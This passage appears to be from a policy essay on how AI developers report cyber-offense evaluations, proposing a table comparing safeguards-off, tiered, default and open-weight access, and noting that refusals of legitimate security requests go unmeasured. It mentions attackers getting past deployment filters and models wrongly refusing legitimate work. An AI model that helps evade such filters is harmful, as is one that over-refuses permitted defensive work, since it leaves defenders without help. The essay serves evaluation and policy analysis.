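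The proposal focuses on misuse and leaves out much of what a defender needs. Bowen and colleagues write that safeguards should stop harm "while preserving beneficial capabilities", but none of their recommended tests measures how many legitimate requests a model refuses. They also treat the model with safeguards as one product, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic now offer several levels of access. They don't ask companies to use the same tasks, scaffold and budget when testing with and without safeguards. A developer could therefore follow the proposal by publishing a score from a 100-million-token attack with safeguards off and a refusal rate on single questions with them on, even though the two results can't be directly compared.

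### A report that covers both sides

A single table could fill these gaps. Each row would cover a form of access that some attacker or defender has. The tasks and scaffold would be the same in every row, and spending limits would be in dollars. The version below uses published ExploitGym results for GPT-5.5.

| Access | Attack tasks solved, small budget | Attack tasks solved, large budget | Defensive tasks solved, large budget | Legitimate requests stopped |
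|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards off | No data | 13.4% | No data | No data |
| Top tier (GPT-5.5-Cyber) | No data | 39.5%, in a different setup | No data | No data |
| Middle tier | No data | No data | No data | No data |
| Default account, asking openly | 0% | 0% | No data | No data |
| Default account, trying to get past the safeguards | No data | No data | No data | No data |
| Open-weight model (GLM-5.1) | No data | 0.4% | No data | No data |

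A reader can estimate each side's usable score by taking the best result among the rows that side can reach within its budget. An attacker with a default account and GLM-5.1 would score 0.4%. A defender with only a default account would score 0%, and one with approved, unfiltered access would score 13.4%. The tested score overstated the default defender's ability by 13.4 points, but this attacker's lead was only 0.4 points. An attacker who got past the filter could have a much larger lead, so the row for that case matters even if a developer shares it only with government testers. GLM-5.3 would probably also score higher than GLM-5.1.

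Current system cards supply different parts of the table. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 has attack scores with safeguards on and off, but the card for Opus 5 has them only with safeguards off. The Opus 5 card also covers attempts to get past the safeguards, and it reports refusals of legitimate requests, but only with the deployment filter off. OpenAI has compared default access with both Daybreak tiers, but it counted completed requests rather than working exploits.

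OpenAI has also tested the two Daybreak tiers on a task closer to defensive work. The model gets the current version of an open-source project, looks for new flaws and writes a report. OpenAI grades how serious the flaws are, how accurately the model rates their severity and how good the report is. GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red did better than GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue. The comparison doesn't include Sol on a default account, so it doesn't show what users without Daybreak access could get.

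Filling in the default row of attack scores should take developers little effort, because the filter cuts most exploit-building runs short, as it did for GPT-5.5 in ExploitGym. The defensive columns would take more effort, because developers would first have to agree on a set of tasks that represents what security teams do.
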